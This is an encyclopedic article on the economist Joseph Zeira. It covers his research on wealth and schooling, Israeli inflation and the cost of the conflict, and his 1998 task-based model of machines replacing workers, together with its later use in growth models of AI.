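# Joseph Zeira: economist of growth, inequality and automation

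## Education, university posts and research on inequality, information and Israel

Joseph Zeira (born 1950) is an Israeli macroeconomist who studies growth, inequality and the economy of Israel. He has spent his career at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Economists who study artificial intelligence cite him mainly for one article, "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth" (1998), which models technical progress as machines taking over tasks that workers had done. Most of his other research has little to do with automation. Among macroeconomists he is at least as well known for a theory of how the distribution of wealth affects a country's output. In Israel he has written and campaigned on inequality and the economic cost of the conflict with the Palestinians.

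### Education and appointments

Zeira earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics at the Hebrew University in 1971. After military service, he returned for a master's degree in mathematics, which he finished in 1976. He then moved to economics and completed a doctorate at the same university in 1983. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard in 1984–85 and held a second fellowship at MIT in 1985.

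That year he joined the economics department in Jerusalem as a lecturer. He became senior lecturer in 1991, associate professor in 1998 and full professor in 2007, and has held the university's Chilewich chair since 2006. He has also visited Brown (1990), Harvard's economics department (1991), Brandeis (1997), Harvard's Kennedy School of Government (2001–2003), the University of Crete (2007) and Northwestern (2018 and 2019). His page on RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists four working papers in the Kennedy School's 2002 series, on subjects ranging from early retirement to inflation in medieval France.

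He also has a part-time post at LUISS Guido Carli, a university in Rome, according to an undated staff profile, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prof. Joseph Zeira*. Accounts of his career give either 2008 or 2009 as the start of that post, and his entry in LUISS's research catalogue, *Zeira, Joseph*, gives no starting date. The National Library of Israel's *Zeira, Joseph* cites his website for the title of professor of economics in Jerusalem in August 2023, and the Hebrew University records research activity by him as late as 2025.

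### What growth theory tries to explain

Growth theorists study why output per worker rises over time and why it is so much higher in some countries than in others. Output per worker is a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, divided by the number of people who work. Productivity is how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). The labor share is the part of the income from production that goes to workers as pay, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital.

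Output per worker can grow because each worker has more capital to work with. In the 1950s the American economist Robert Solow proposed a way to find out how much of the growth this accounts for:

growth in output per worker = capital share × growth in capital per worker + Solow residual

Suppose that output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 3 percent a year, and that the capital share is one third. Extra capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output per worker. The other two points, which it does not account for, are the Solow residual. Economists usually read the residual as technical progress, but it also reflects better management and errors in measuring capital. It includes the effect of better schooling too, unless the economist counts skill separately as "human capital", the earning power that people build up through education and experience.

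The formula leaves out what technical progress consists of and who gets the schooling. Zeira addressed the first question in the 1998 paper and the second in the work that established his reputation.

### Wealth, schooling and learning

In "Income Distribution and Macroeconomics" (1993), Zeira and the economist Oded Galor showed how the distribution of wealth can affect a country's output. In their model everyone has the same ability, but schooling has a fixed cost and is worth little if left unfinished. Borrowers also pay more interest than savers earn, because lenders must spend money to ensure repayment. Children who inherit enough go to school, earn more and leave enough for their own children to do the same. Those who inherit too little find borrowing too expensive, stay unskilled and leave little. Two countries with the same average wealth can therefore end up with different average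 incomes, and an education subsidy can raise output as well as being fair. Strawczynski (2018), in *Book Review*, calls this Zeira's most influential contribution and notes that the *Review of Economic Studies* named it one of the eleven most influential papers of the journal's first eighty years.

The model also predicts that some inequality can help a very poor country, where an equal division of wealth might leave nobody able to afford schooling. Markus Brückner and Daniel Lederman tested this on data from many countries for 1970 to 2010. A rise of one point in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, was associated with income per person about 2.3 percent higher in a country a quarter of the way up the world ranking of initial income, and about 5.3 percent lower in one three quarters of the way up. Both results are in the direction Galor and Zeira predicted, though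 comparisons between countries can't show that credit for schooling is the whole reason. Zeira returned to the subject with John Hassler and José Rodríguez Mora in "Inequality and Mobility" (2007), which treats the gap between high and low wages and the chance that a child will cross it as jointly determined by the economy.

Zeira has also studied how people act when they don't know how far an expansion can go. He began with investment under uncertainty. In "Investment as a Process of Search" (1987), a firm that is unsure how much capital it can profitably use searches for the answer by investing. In "Informational Cycles" (1994) and "Informational Overshooting, Booms, and Crashes" (1999), he applied similar reasoning to whole economies and stock markets, where nobody knows the potential for growth and everyone learns about it gradually.

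A hypothetical example shows how learning alone can produce a boom and a crash. Suppose a new market can grow to a final size between 100 and 200, and investors think every size in that range is equally likely. Their best guess is 150. Once the market reaches 160 and is still growing, they can rule out the smaller sizes, so their best guess rises to 180 and share prices rise with it. If growth then stops at 160, the guess immediately drops to 160 and prices fall too, even though the market is larger than investors first expected. The theory is appealing because it explains the crash without assuming that investors were foolish. This also makes it hard to test, because an observer who sees only the prices will have trouble telling such a crash from the end of an ordinary mania.

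### The inflation of October 1983

Expectations also do most of the work in Zeira's best-known paper on Israeli history, which he wrote with the American macroeconomist Thomas Sargent. Israeli inflation rose in steps. It averaged 45 percent a year in 1973–1978, ran at about 120 percent from 1979, and jumped in October 1983 to about 400 percent, where it stayed until the government's stabilization plan of July 1985. (These figures come from a chapter that Zeira wrote with Tal Wolfson and Saeb Bamya for a volume edited by Arnon and Bamya (2015), *Economics and Politics in the Israeli Palestinian Conflict*.)

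The last jump in prices came in October 1983, just after a scandal. Sargent and Zeira recount in *A Bout of Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, an early version of the paper, that Israeli banks had long manipulated the prices of their own shares, which had now collapsed. The government promised to compensate the shareholders, but only after four or five years. It had not yet paid anything when prices jumped, so it is not obvious why they did.

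Sargent and Zeira (2011), in *Israel 1983*, explain the jump with an argument that Sargent and Neil Wallace made in 1981. A government that takes on debt and does not raise taxes to repay it will eventually have to repay it with newly printed money. People who foresee this expect their cash to lose value, so they spend it now, and prices rise years before the printing starts. This explains October 1983 only if the public believed the promise, understood that it added to the public debt, and expected the government to print money rather than raise taxes or cut spending.

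The theory depends mostly on the third belief, and the evidence for that belief is indirect. It would have been reasonable, because the government's deficit averaged 15 percent of GDP in the years after 1973 and the government covered about a third of that by printing money, according to the chapter in Arnon and Bamya. The end of the episode also fits the theory. By Strawczynski's figures, inflation dropped from 450 percent in 1985 to 20 percent in 1986, again before the compensation fell due. But the 1985 plan changed the actual budget as well as expectations about future ones, so the fall in inflation is weaker evidence for the theory than the rise.

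### What the conflict costs Israel

Throughout his work on Israel, Zeira tries to explain why the deficits were so large, and he attributes them mainly to defense. In the 2015 chapter, he and his co-authors trace military spending from around 7 percent of GDP before the 1967 war to an average of 20 percent after it, and to more than 30 percent for a few years after the 1973 war. Interest on the debt and subsidies for basic goods then increased spending further, and by 1984 net public debt had reached 150 percent of GDP. They argue that peace with Egypt made the 1985 stabilization possible, because without Egypt the Arab states could not form a military coalition against Israel. They support this with an earlier statistical study by Strawczynski and Zeira. Before 1985, Israeli defense spending rose and fell with that of Egypt, Jordan and Syria, but afterward the relationship turned negative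 and much weaker.

The official defense figure for 2011 was 6.8 percent of GDP. Zeira, Wolfson and Bamya argue that it leaves out almost half of the true cost, and they add the missing items.

| Cost of the conflict to Israel, 2011 | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Official defense spending | 6.8 |
| Skill and earning power lost through conscription | 4.3 |
| Shelter rooms that the law requires in new homes | 0.49 |
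| Security guards | 0.37 |
| Output lost through deaths, and payments to civilian victims | 0.27 |
| Land that the army uses | 0.22 |
| Veterans' fund, emergency stocks and other budget items | 0.26 |
| Total | 12.7 |

Conscription is by far the largest addition. The three took the average wage of Jewish men at each age, which climbed from about 4,000 shekels a month at 21 to 12,000 at 67, and shifted the curve three years earlier, as if each man had started his career at 18 instead of after the army. They made a similar calculation for women, who serve two years. The gap between the real and shifted curves, multiplied by the number of workers of each age who had served, came to 12.9 billion shekels a year, or 4.3 percent of all wages. In growth theory, a more skilled workforce makes new machines and buildings more profitable, so investment rises until output has grown in the same proportion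 as skill. The 4.3 percent of wages therefore becomes 4.3 percent of GDP. An earlier estimate by Wolfson, which left out the extra investment, was 3.7 percent for 2008.

This item makes up nearly three quarters of what the authors add to the official figure, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that military service teaches no skills that employers later pay for. They address the objection that army intelligence and technology units train many of the people who go on to work in Israel's high-tech industry. They reply that such soldiers still need a degree afterwards and are a small share of all conscripts, though secrecy kept them from measuring how many serve in those units. They think that 4.3 percent is, if anything, too low, since many Israelis travel for a year after the army and then study while raising a family. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, which also counts some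 hidden costs but defines them much more narrowly, arrived at a total of only 7.7 percent for the same year.

The chapter also covers the benefits, which fall far short of the costs. American military aid had shrunk to about 1 percent of GDP. Arms exports came to about 2 percent, though perhaps only half of that was value added in Israel, and the authors expect that other industries would replace them in time.

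They also connect three of Israel's recessions (1989, 1997–1999 and 2000–2004) with escalations of the conflict with the Palestinians. The country had two recessions in its first three decades and four, including these, in the next three. The short conventional wars had raised government spending and so kept demand up. An uprising, by contrast, drags on without a clear result, and meanwhile firms put off investment, tourists stay away and people go out shopping less. The mechanism is plausible, but four recessions are limited evidence, and they also attribute two of the three to other causes, namely the end of a building boom that followed mass immigration and a worldwide downturn.

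They base their estimate of what peace might save on Israel's treaty with Egypt. Defense costs fell by half in the ten years after that treaty, and a similar fall would take the full cost from about 13 percent of GDP to less than 7. The comparison is loose, because the treaty with Egypt removed the threat of a large conventional army and an agreement with the Palestinians would not. Writing during the Gaza war of July and August 2014, they close by arguing that the main reason for an agreement is to save lives rather than money.

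### The book, its reviewer and public roles

In *The Israeli Economy*, Zeira (2021) put two decades of this research into a general history. He begins in 1922, when about ninety thousand Jews lived in a poor country, and tries to explain how that country became one of the richest in the world. Output grew by about 10 percent a year until 1973 and by about 3.5 percent afterwards. Zeira attributes the faster growth to public investment in education and large transfers of money from abroad. He argues that the neoliberal policies of recent decades, such as privatization and tight budgets, did not improve economic performance and made Israeli society far more unequal. Library Journal's reviewer found the account largely sympathetic to Israel, but more critical from the 1970s on.

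The Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes Zeira as an active member of the Aix Group, a body of Israeli, Palestinian and international researchers who study the economics of a possible peace agreement. By 2015 he sat on its steering committee. In 2011 he headed a team of economists who supported that year's Israeli protest movement, and in 2014 he was a member of a government committee on reducing poverty. In the introduction to the book, he acknowledges that his involvement reflects his social and political preferences, and writes of "the need to separate science from personal views."

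Michel Strawczynski, who reviewed an earlier version of the book in 2018, was well placed to judge whether Zeira had managed it, but he was hardly neutral. He had been Zeira's student and co-author, and had worked at the Bank of Israel, the country's central bank. Strawczynski does not dispute the book's estimate that the conflict costs 15.2 percent of GDP, which is higher than the 2015 chapter's estimate. He calls the number "remarkably high" and the calculation the most interesting result on its subject.

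Strawczynski disagrees with Zeira about the central bank. Zeira stresses that a supervisor who wants stable banks tends to limit competition among them. Strawczynski accepts that the two goals conflict, but thinks Zeira passes judgment without giving the other side. He argues that a politician in charge of bank supervision would be afraid to annoy voters, whereas the Bank of Israel was free to take unpopular steps during the housing boom, such as limiting mortgages to 75 percent of the price for a first home and 50 percent for investors. He has a similar complaint about Zeira's treatment of the bank's foreign currency purchases. Zeira writes about their cost, and Strawczynski answers that they can protect exporters from a sudden rise in the shekel and that more than forty countries intervene in the same way. He admits that his argument covers only the short run, and on both points he is defending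 a former employer. Still, his objections are fair, since the book gives verdicts on questions that divide economists.

Zeira estimates that human capital contributes close to 40 percent of Israel's output per worker, slightly more than estimates for other countries. Strawczynski would like the quality of schooling counted as well as the years, since Israeli adults score below the rich-country average on skills tests. Israel also has little physical capital for so rich a country. In theory, that should make new machines unusually profitable and attract investment until the shortage is gone, but the investment has not come. Zeira suggests that the uncertain security situation may be the reason, and leaves the question to later researchers as one of the most interesting puzzles about the Israeli economy.

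## Machines that replace workers: the 1998 model and its extensions

Zeira's work on automation began as an attempt to explain why gaps in output per worker between countries are so large and last for generations, even though most machines are for sale to anyone who can pay. In the working paper *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1995) argued that small differences in countries' underlying conditions can cause gaps this large if technical progress consists of machines that do workers' jobs. The working paper grew into an article, *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998). Its main results are that producers adopt such machines only in countries with high productivity, and that adoption then greatly amplifies the productivity differences between countries.

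The idea of treating production as a set of tasks predates Zeira's 1998 model. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first such model to David Champernowne, who published it in 1961. Champernowne used tasks to explain where the aggregate production function comes from, the formula that links a country's total output to its total labor and capital. Zeira put the tasks into a model of a whole growing economy, in which wages and the choice of technology affect each other.

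### When a machine is worth buying

In the model, producers make one final good out of many intermediate goods, or tasks. A worker can do any of the tasks by hand. For some tasks there is also a machine that does the same job with less labor and more capital. Producers choose the cheaper method, so they buy a machine that replaces one worker only if

capital cost of the machine × gross interest rate ≤ wage

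The gross interest rate is what a producer must pay back for each unit of capital, including the unit itself. Periods in these models are long, and a machine wears out within one. Suppose a machine costs 6 units of capital and the gross interest rate is 1.5. Using the machine then costs 6 × 1.5 = 9, so it replaces a worker only where the wage is at least 9. A producer in a country where the wage is 8 knows about the machine and could import it, but employing a worker is cheaper.

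Automation also affects wages. Workers replaced by machines move to the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But the final good requires every task, so when machines make some inputs more plentiful, the work people still do becomes more valuable, which pushes wages up. If producers can get capital at a fixed interest rate, the second effect is stronger whenever the machine is cheaper than the labor it replaces. Wages then rise, and machines that were too expensive before may become worth buying.

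### How a twofold gap becomes fourfold

A simplified version of the model shows how large the amplification can be. Assume that each task gets a fixed share of total spending (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form), that every country can borrow at the same interest rate, and that machines do a share *f* of the tasks. Output then depends on productivity, on capital raised to the power *f* and on labor raised to the power 1 − *f*. Higher productivity also attracts investment, as a more skilled workforce does, until capital has grown in the same proportion as output. The end result is that

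output per worker is proportional to productivity^(1/(1 − f))

With no automation, the exponent on productivity is 1, so a country with twice the productivity of another has twice the output per worker. If machines do half the tasks, the exponent is 2, and the more productive country has four times the output per worker.

Any growth model with mobile capital amplifies differences to some extent. With a capital share of one third, a standard model turns a twofold gap into one of about 2.8 times. Zeira makes *f* depend on wages, so the exponent is larger in countries that are already ahead. Suppose the machine from the example above can do half of all tasks and only people can do the rest. Productivity here means what one worker would produce in an economy without machines.

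| Productivity | Wage without machines | Do producers buy the machine? | Final wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | No | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | Yes | 16 | 32 |
| 24 | 24 | Yes | 64 | 128 |

Each country is twice as productive as the one above it. Of the two that automate, the richer produces four times as much as the other, as the formula implies. The middle country produces more than five times as much as the poorest, because the poorest has no machines. These output figures exaggerate the differences in living standards, since half the output of an automated country goes to pay for capital. Wages in the middle country are only about 2.7 times those in the poorest.

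The example also shows how one round of automation can lead to another. In the middle country, a machine that costs 10 units of capital, or 15 with interest, is not worth buying at the old wage of 12 but is worth buying at the new wage of 16. The gain to workers, however, depends on how much the machine saves. In a country where productivity is exactly 9, machines could take over half the tasks and the wage would still be 9.

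The 1998 model explains why a gap between countries grows, but it takes as given that one country was more productive to begin with. It also takes the arrival of new machines as given, an assumption Zeira dropped in his next paper on the subject.

### Machines as engines of growth

*Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006), first circulated in 2005, moves from differences between countries to the growth of the world economy. Invention now responds to wages. In this model, inventing a machine costs nothing, so somebody does it as soon as producers would want to buy one. Machines get more expensive from one task to the next, without any upper limit, because some jobs, such as engineer and chief executive, are very hard to mechanize.

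In most growth theory, adding capital pays less and less, since a worker who already has several machines gains little from one more. In this model savers can always put new capital into tasks that only people did before. The gross return on capital therefore never falls below *a*/*b*, where *a* is the overall productivity of the economy and *b* is the average cost of a machine over all tasks (a geometric average, so a few extremely expensive machines do not make it infinite). People are impatient, and *ρ* measures by how much. They go on saving enough for the economy to grow only if the return stays above 1 + *ρ*. Growth therefore lasts only if

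a > b(1 + ρ)

and its long-run rate per period is

a / (b(1 + ρ)) − 1

If *b* is 2 and *ρ* is 0.5, productivity *a* has to be above 3 for growth to last. An economy with *a* = 3.6 eventually grows by 20 percent per period forever. One with *a* = 2.9 may industrialize for a while, but its growth gradually stops. If productivity is very low, the economy never begins to industrialize.

Zeira applies this to two regions that differ only in productivity, one above the threshold and one below it. The first grows forever, while output per worker in the second stops rising at a fixed level. A modest difference in productivity therefore leads to an output gap that keeps growing, whereas in the 1998 model it led to a large gap.

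He also uses the threshold to suggest why the industrial revolution happened when it did. The discovery of America brought Western Europe new crops, new land and better seafaring, and may have raised productivity enough to make labor expensive. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person rose by 60 percent between 1500 and 1820 in Western Europe, its overseas offshoots and Japan, but by only 7 percent in the rest of the world. Zeira calls the idea very preliminary, and the figures are weak evidence for it, because higher incomes before 1820 might equally have been an early part of the growth he wants to explain.

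His other candidate is the end of feudalism, which he analyzes through the effect of monopoly. Suppose the firms in each task have enough market power to keep a share *z* of their revenue as profit. That leaves less for wages, and when labor is cheaper, fewer machines are worth buying. In the formulas, *a*(1 − *z*) replaces *a*. If ten firms compete in each task, the standard oligopoly theory Zeira uses implies a profit of one tenth of revenue. Growth in the example then falls from 20 percent to 8 percent, and it stops if there are only six firms.

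In AK models, the growth theories closest to this one, higher profits encourage investment and speed up growth. Zeira gets the opposite result because wages rather than profits motivate investment in his model. Invention is also free in the model. If inventors had large costs to recover, monopoly profits would give them a reason to invent, and the case against monopoly would be less clear. Elsewhere in the paper, he considers costly invention to ask whether economies with larger populations grow faster. They do at first, because more users share the cost of each invention, but the advantage fades as the population grows because every user still has to pay for the machine itself.

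The basic version of the model also implies that the labor share falls to zero, which conflicts with two centuries of fairly stable shares. Zeira avoids this by adding services, such as education, the arts and personal care, and assuming that machines can never help produce them. Automation makes goods cheap relative to labor, so the price of services rises with wages. Consumers keep spending a fixed part of their budget on services, and workers move from manufacturing to services until almost everyone works there. If consumers spend two thirds of their budget on services, and *ρ* is 3 (Zeira's figure for a period of 30 years), the labor share settles at 60 percent.

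That is close to the actual figure, but the result depends on the assumptions about services. If consumers spent half their budget on services instead of two thirds, the same formula would give a labor share of 43 percent. If machines could also do the service jobs, nothing in the model would keep the labor share from falling.

### Does expensive labor attract machines?

Zeira and his co-authors later looked for evidence in data from many countries. The work closest to the 1998 model concerns labor regulation. In some countries it is expensive to dismiss workers, which adds to the cost of employing people, and particularly people with few skills, whom firms dismiss more often. If expensive labor attracts machines, strict regulation should lead firms to mechanize low-skill work more and high-skill work less. (Machines can replace both kinds of worker. A dishwasher does low-skill work, while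 satellite navigation took over from trained navigators.)

In *Technology and Labor Regulations* (2017), Alesina, Battisti and Zeira tested this with data on 15 countries. They divided the capital in each country's high-skill industries by the capital in its low-skill industries, and compared the ratio with an index of employment protection that runs from 0 to 6. Each extra point of protection was associated with a ratio about 0.39 lower, compared with an average ratio of 3.4. The lightly regulated United States had a ratio of 4.39 in 1994–2005, while eleven Western European countries averaged 3.51. The test is a good one because a standard model, in which firms can't choose their technology, predicts that regulation raises the ratio.

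The relationship was negative in all six versions of the test, but its size ranged from −0.19 to −1.52, so the direction is much more certain than the size. The other evidence is weaker. Alesina and colleagues also expected regulation to lower productivity in high-skill industries and, if the effect on technology was strong enough, to raise it in low-skill ones, with a similar pattern in patents. Both patterns appeared at first, but when the researchers allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year, the productivity results became "inconclusive at best" and the pattern in patents disappeared. That suggests the original patterns may have come from worldwide trends, since deregulation and the growth of high technology happened over the same decades. Alesina and colleagues conclude that the data support some but not all of the predictions, which is more cautious than the abstract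 of the published article, Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2018).

The capital result bears on why the pay gap between skilled and unskilled Americans has grown. Economists usually attribute this to technology that favors skill. Alesina and colleagues raise the possibility that the technology was itself partly a response to wages, because deregulation made unskilled labor cheap and so steered investment toward machines for skilled work.

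### Older workers

In the task models, people who lose their work to a machine eventually find other work. In *Technical Progress and Early Retirement* (2004), Avner Ahituv and Zeira studied older workers, for whom this is harder. A new technology makes some existing skills obsolete, and a worker of 60 has few years left to benefit from retraining. Ahituv and Zeira call this the erosion effect. A wage effect works in the opposite direction, because technical progress raises pay across the economy and gives older people a reason to keep working.

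They took American men over 50 from the Health and Retirement Study, which includes job histories, and matched them with productivity growth in their industries. Men from industries with faster technical progress were more likely to be out of work. They tested and rejected an implication of the reverse explanation, that some industries had raised their productivity by laying off their least productive older workers. They then studied the whole economy over time, using a statistical method that separates lasting technical progress from temporary ups and downs. Technical progress reduced the share of men over 55 in the labor force, so the erosion effect was stronger overall. The published version, Ahituv and Zeira (2011), again finds support for both effects.

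Participation among American men aged 55 to 64 fell from 86.7 percent in 1948 to 62.6 percent in 1996. Pensions and rising wealth are the usual explanations, and Ahituv and Zeira present theirs as an additional one. *A new look at technical progress and early retirement* (2016) re-examined the question by measuring technical change over each person's whole working life. It found a more complicated pattern, in which the erosion effect was stronger when technical change was small and the wage effect was stronger when it was large. Neither study tests the 1998 model directly, because in Ahituv and Zeira's theory new technology makes workers who learn it more productive rather than replacing them with machines.

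### Do poor countries catch up?

In *Convergence and Divergence*, Battisti, Di Vaio and Zeira (2020) returned to a question from 1995. Many earlier studies had found that, among otherwise similar countries, those with lower output grow faster, and that about 2 percent of some gap closes every year. Economists often concluded that poor countries were catching up with rich ones, but other studies found that incomes around the world were moving further apart.

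The three authors reconciled these findings by separating output from productivity, using data on 103 countries for 1970–2017. Each year, a country's output per worker closes about 2 percent of the gap between its current level and the level that the country's own productivity can support, so half the gap is gone after about 35 years. Whether countries catch up with one another therefore depends on productivity. The authors measured how closely each country followed productivity growth in the United States, which they treat as the technological leader. A country that scores 1 keeps pace with American productivity growth, and one that scores 0.5 gets half of it.

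| Region | Part of US productivity growth that countries followed, 1970–2017 |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 1.84 |
| Eastern Europe | 1.15 |
| Rich countries (most of the OECD) | 0.74 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.23 |
| Central and South America | 0.15 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −0.02 |
| All 102 countries | 0.59 |

For Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, the averages are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rich countries' score rises to 0.83 if the data stop in 2008, so part of their shortfall comes from the financial crisis. Battisti and colleagues are cautious about the East Asian figure because it reflects a period of rapid catching up that can't continue indefinitely. When they separated education from technology, they found that education levels stabilized over time, while the technology gaps grew even faster than the gaps in overall productivity.

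Battisti and colleagues count the productivity gaps they found as support for theories in which countries adopt technology unevenly, including the 1998 model. The gaps fit those theories, but they don't favor Zeira's explanation over the others, because the test includes neither wages nor the price of machines. Battisti and colleagues also calculate productivity from the Solow residual, so the gaps even count against the original model in one respect. If all progress came in the form of machines, statisticians would record it as growth in capital and the residual would be zero, as Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge.

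## How economists of artificial intelligence adapted the model

Zeira's 1998 paper was about rich and poor countries, and economists began to apply it to AI only around 2016. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) cite both that paper and his *Machines as Engines of Growth*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) named Zeira's 1998 paper and Acemoglu and Restrepo's as the two papers they built on.

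Aghion and his co-authors treat AI as the latest stage in at least two hundred years of automation, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. In their view, AI differs from earlier machines mainly in the tasks it can take over, such as driving, legal work and reading medical scans. Economists can therefore check a model of AI against the record of earlier automation. The simple version of Zeira's model that Aghion and his co-authors used did not fit that record.

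### The short form and the objection to it

As in the simplified version of Zeira's model, each task gets a fixed share of total spending. One unit of a task takes one unit of labor or, once a machine exists, one unit of capital. If producers divide the economy's capital *K* among the automated tasks and its labor *L* among the rest in the best way, output *Y* is (apart from an unimportant constant)

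Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here *A* is productivity and *α* is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. It is also the capital share.

Growth in output per worker then equals *g*, the growth rate of *A*, plus *α* times the growth of capital per worker. A country that invests a constant part of its income ends up with capital growing as fast as output. Long-run growth per worker is therefore *g* plus *α* times itself, which works out as

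growth = g / (1 − α)

If *g* is 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and by 3 percent when they do two thirds. In Zeira's work, the same multiplier, 1/(1 − *α*), amplifies productivity gaps between countries. Aghion and colleagues apply it to a single country's growth over time.

Zeira's model implies that if automation has been spreading since the industrial revolution, growth and the capital share should both have risen. Economists of artificial intelligence objected that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

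The part about the capital share is hard to avoid, because in the short form that share is *α*. The part about growth depends on what other progress occurs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 survey by Trammell and Korinek, shows that a rise in *α* leaves long-run growth unchanged if all other progress makes workers, but not capital, more effective. Zeira had met a version of the problem himself, and in his 2006 paper he kept the labor share from falling to zero by adding services that machines can never produce.

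### New tasks, or tasks that are hard to replace

Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by letting research either automate existing tasks or create new ones, which people do at first. Suppose machines do 40 of 100 tasks. Automating ten more would raise their share to half, but if 25 new tasks for people appear in the meantime, machines do 50 of 125, which is still 40 percent. As long as the two kinds of research keep pace with each other, the capital share and the growth rate stay constant even though automation never stops.

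Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed and change the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one task's output with another's when relative prices change. The elasticity is exactly one in the short form, but they set it below one, which makes a large output of one task a poor replacement for the output of another. With an elasticity of one half, for example, an economy that starts with equal amounts of every task and then gets an unlimited supply of half of them only doubles its output. The tasks that people still do become "weak links" that limit total output.

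This also changes who earns what. When machines make some goods cheap, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so a smaller part of total spending goes to those goods and a larger part to the work that only people do. The economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. If *β* is the share of tasks that machines do and *σ* is the elasticity, then

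capital share / labor share = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

More automation raises the capital share. More capital per worker lowers it if *σ* is below one and has no effect if *σ* is one.

| Capital per worker | Tasks done by machines | Capital share if *σ* = 1 | Capital share if *σ* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% | 50% |

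In the right-hand column, a country that doubles its capital per worker has to automate another 9 percent of its tasks to keep its capital share constant. The capital share can therefore stay stable while automation continues, but only if automation proceeds at the right speed.

In one simulation, machines start with no tasks and take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones every year. The capital share rises to about a third and stays there, so workers still earn about two thirds of all income while doing a shrinking share of the tasks. The capital share levels off this way only if automation is the sole form of technical progress and is not too fast relative to investment. If it is too fast, the capital share goes to 100 percent.

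When existing machines can also improve, Aghion and colleagues find that the capital share or the growth rate generally rises over time, and sometimes both do. They can reproduce recent American experience, a high capital share with slow growth, by assuming that thirty-year periods of automation alternate with thirty-year pauses. An elasticity below one therefore allows for the stable capital share and growth of the past but doesn't really explain them.

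The paper's most dramatic results come from applying the same structure to research. If machines do every task in producing new ideas, the equations give infinite income within a finite time. With an elasticity below one, leaving even a small share of research tasks to humans prevents this. With an elasticity of one, as in the short form, it can happen even when machines do only part of the work in production and research. Others drew these conclusions using Zeira's framework. Neither his 1998 model nor the basic version of his 2006 model includes researchers for AI to replace.

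### Machines that exist but stay unused

In 1998, Zeira mainly asked when producers buy a machine that is already for sale. Most of the AI literature reduces this question to a technical assumption. In the later book chapter, Aghion and colleagues note that capital rather than labor does the automated tasks only if a condition holds, and add, "We assume this condition holds."

Trammell and Korinek write out the condition that there must be more capital for each task that machines can do than labor for each task that they can't. If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per worker. This is Zeira's adoption condition in another form, because a unit of labor costs more than a unit of capital only when capital is that plentiful.

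If saving is too low to meet the condition, people keep doing some tasks that machines could do. Wages then equal the cost of renting capital and stop rising, and saving sets a limit on growth.

The assumption can reasonably be defended because, for any fixed set of tasks, the condition eventually holds if capital grows faster than the labor force, as it has in rich countries. But it excludes the case Zeira wrote the paper to explain, in which a poor country could import a machine but has no reason to. It also removes the feedback from wages to automation, since in the short form *α* changes only when the economist changes it.

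### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Zeira's model is still a standard starting point. In slides from an October 2025 talk, posted by the Hoover Institution (2025), the modeling begins with "The Zeira 1998 Model". Several recent papers apply it to questions Zeira did not ask.

Nayebi's *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025, since revised) combines Zeira's tasks with Solow's treatment of saving in what it calls a "Solow-Zeira" model. Nayebi asks how productive AI must become before public revenue from it could pay for a transfer to everyone of 11 percent of GDP, or $12,000 a year for each American adult. The model fixes the share of tasks that can be automated at 42 percent and allows no new ones. It assumes that running costs take 60 percent of the income from AI and that the government gets 14.5 percent of the rest, roughly the effective American corporate tax rate.

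On those assumptions, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If the government captured a third of the income instead, 3.2 times would be enough. At the current rate of capture, a transfer of 5 percent of GDP would require AI to be about 3.3 times as productive.

These modest-sounding multiples imply large AI incomes. At 14.5 percent of the remaining 40 percent, the government collects 5.8 percent of AI's gross income. For that to equal 11 percent of GDP, AI's gross income would have to be about 1.9 times GDP, which is impossible because the model counts that income as part of GDP. The 5.6 figure therefore can't occur in Nayebi's model. The 3.2 figure is possible, but it requires AI income of 83 percent of GDP, which would leave workers with a sixth. The equation for output is also odd, because better AI lowers output when capital and labor are unchanged.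 Nayebi's more general point, that the government's share of the income matters as well as the technology, does not depend on these numbers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, credit Zeira's article, along with later work by others, with beginning the literature on task-based growth. They also bring back a cost test. In their model a firm uses a machine for a task when

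machine's output per unit of capital / cost of capital ≥ worker's output / wage

If a worker costs three times as much as a unit of capital, a firm will use capital instead once a unit produces at least a third as much as the worker. Jones and Tonetti use this test to follow one country through time, whereas Zeira compared many countries.

At the moment of switching, the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American data. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of the growth in the Solow residual from then until 2023. Automation adds to the residual in their model, unlike in Zeira's original, because machines improve at each task as well as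 growing in number.

The estimate depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

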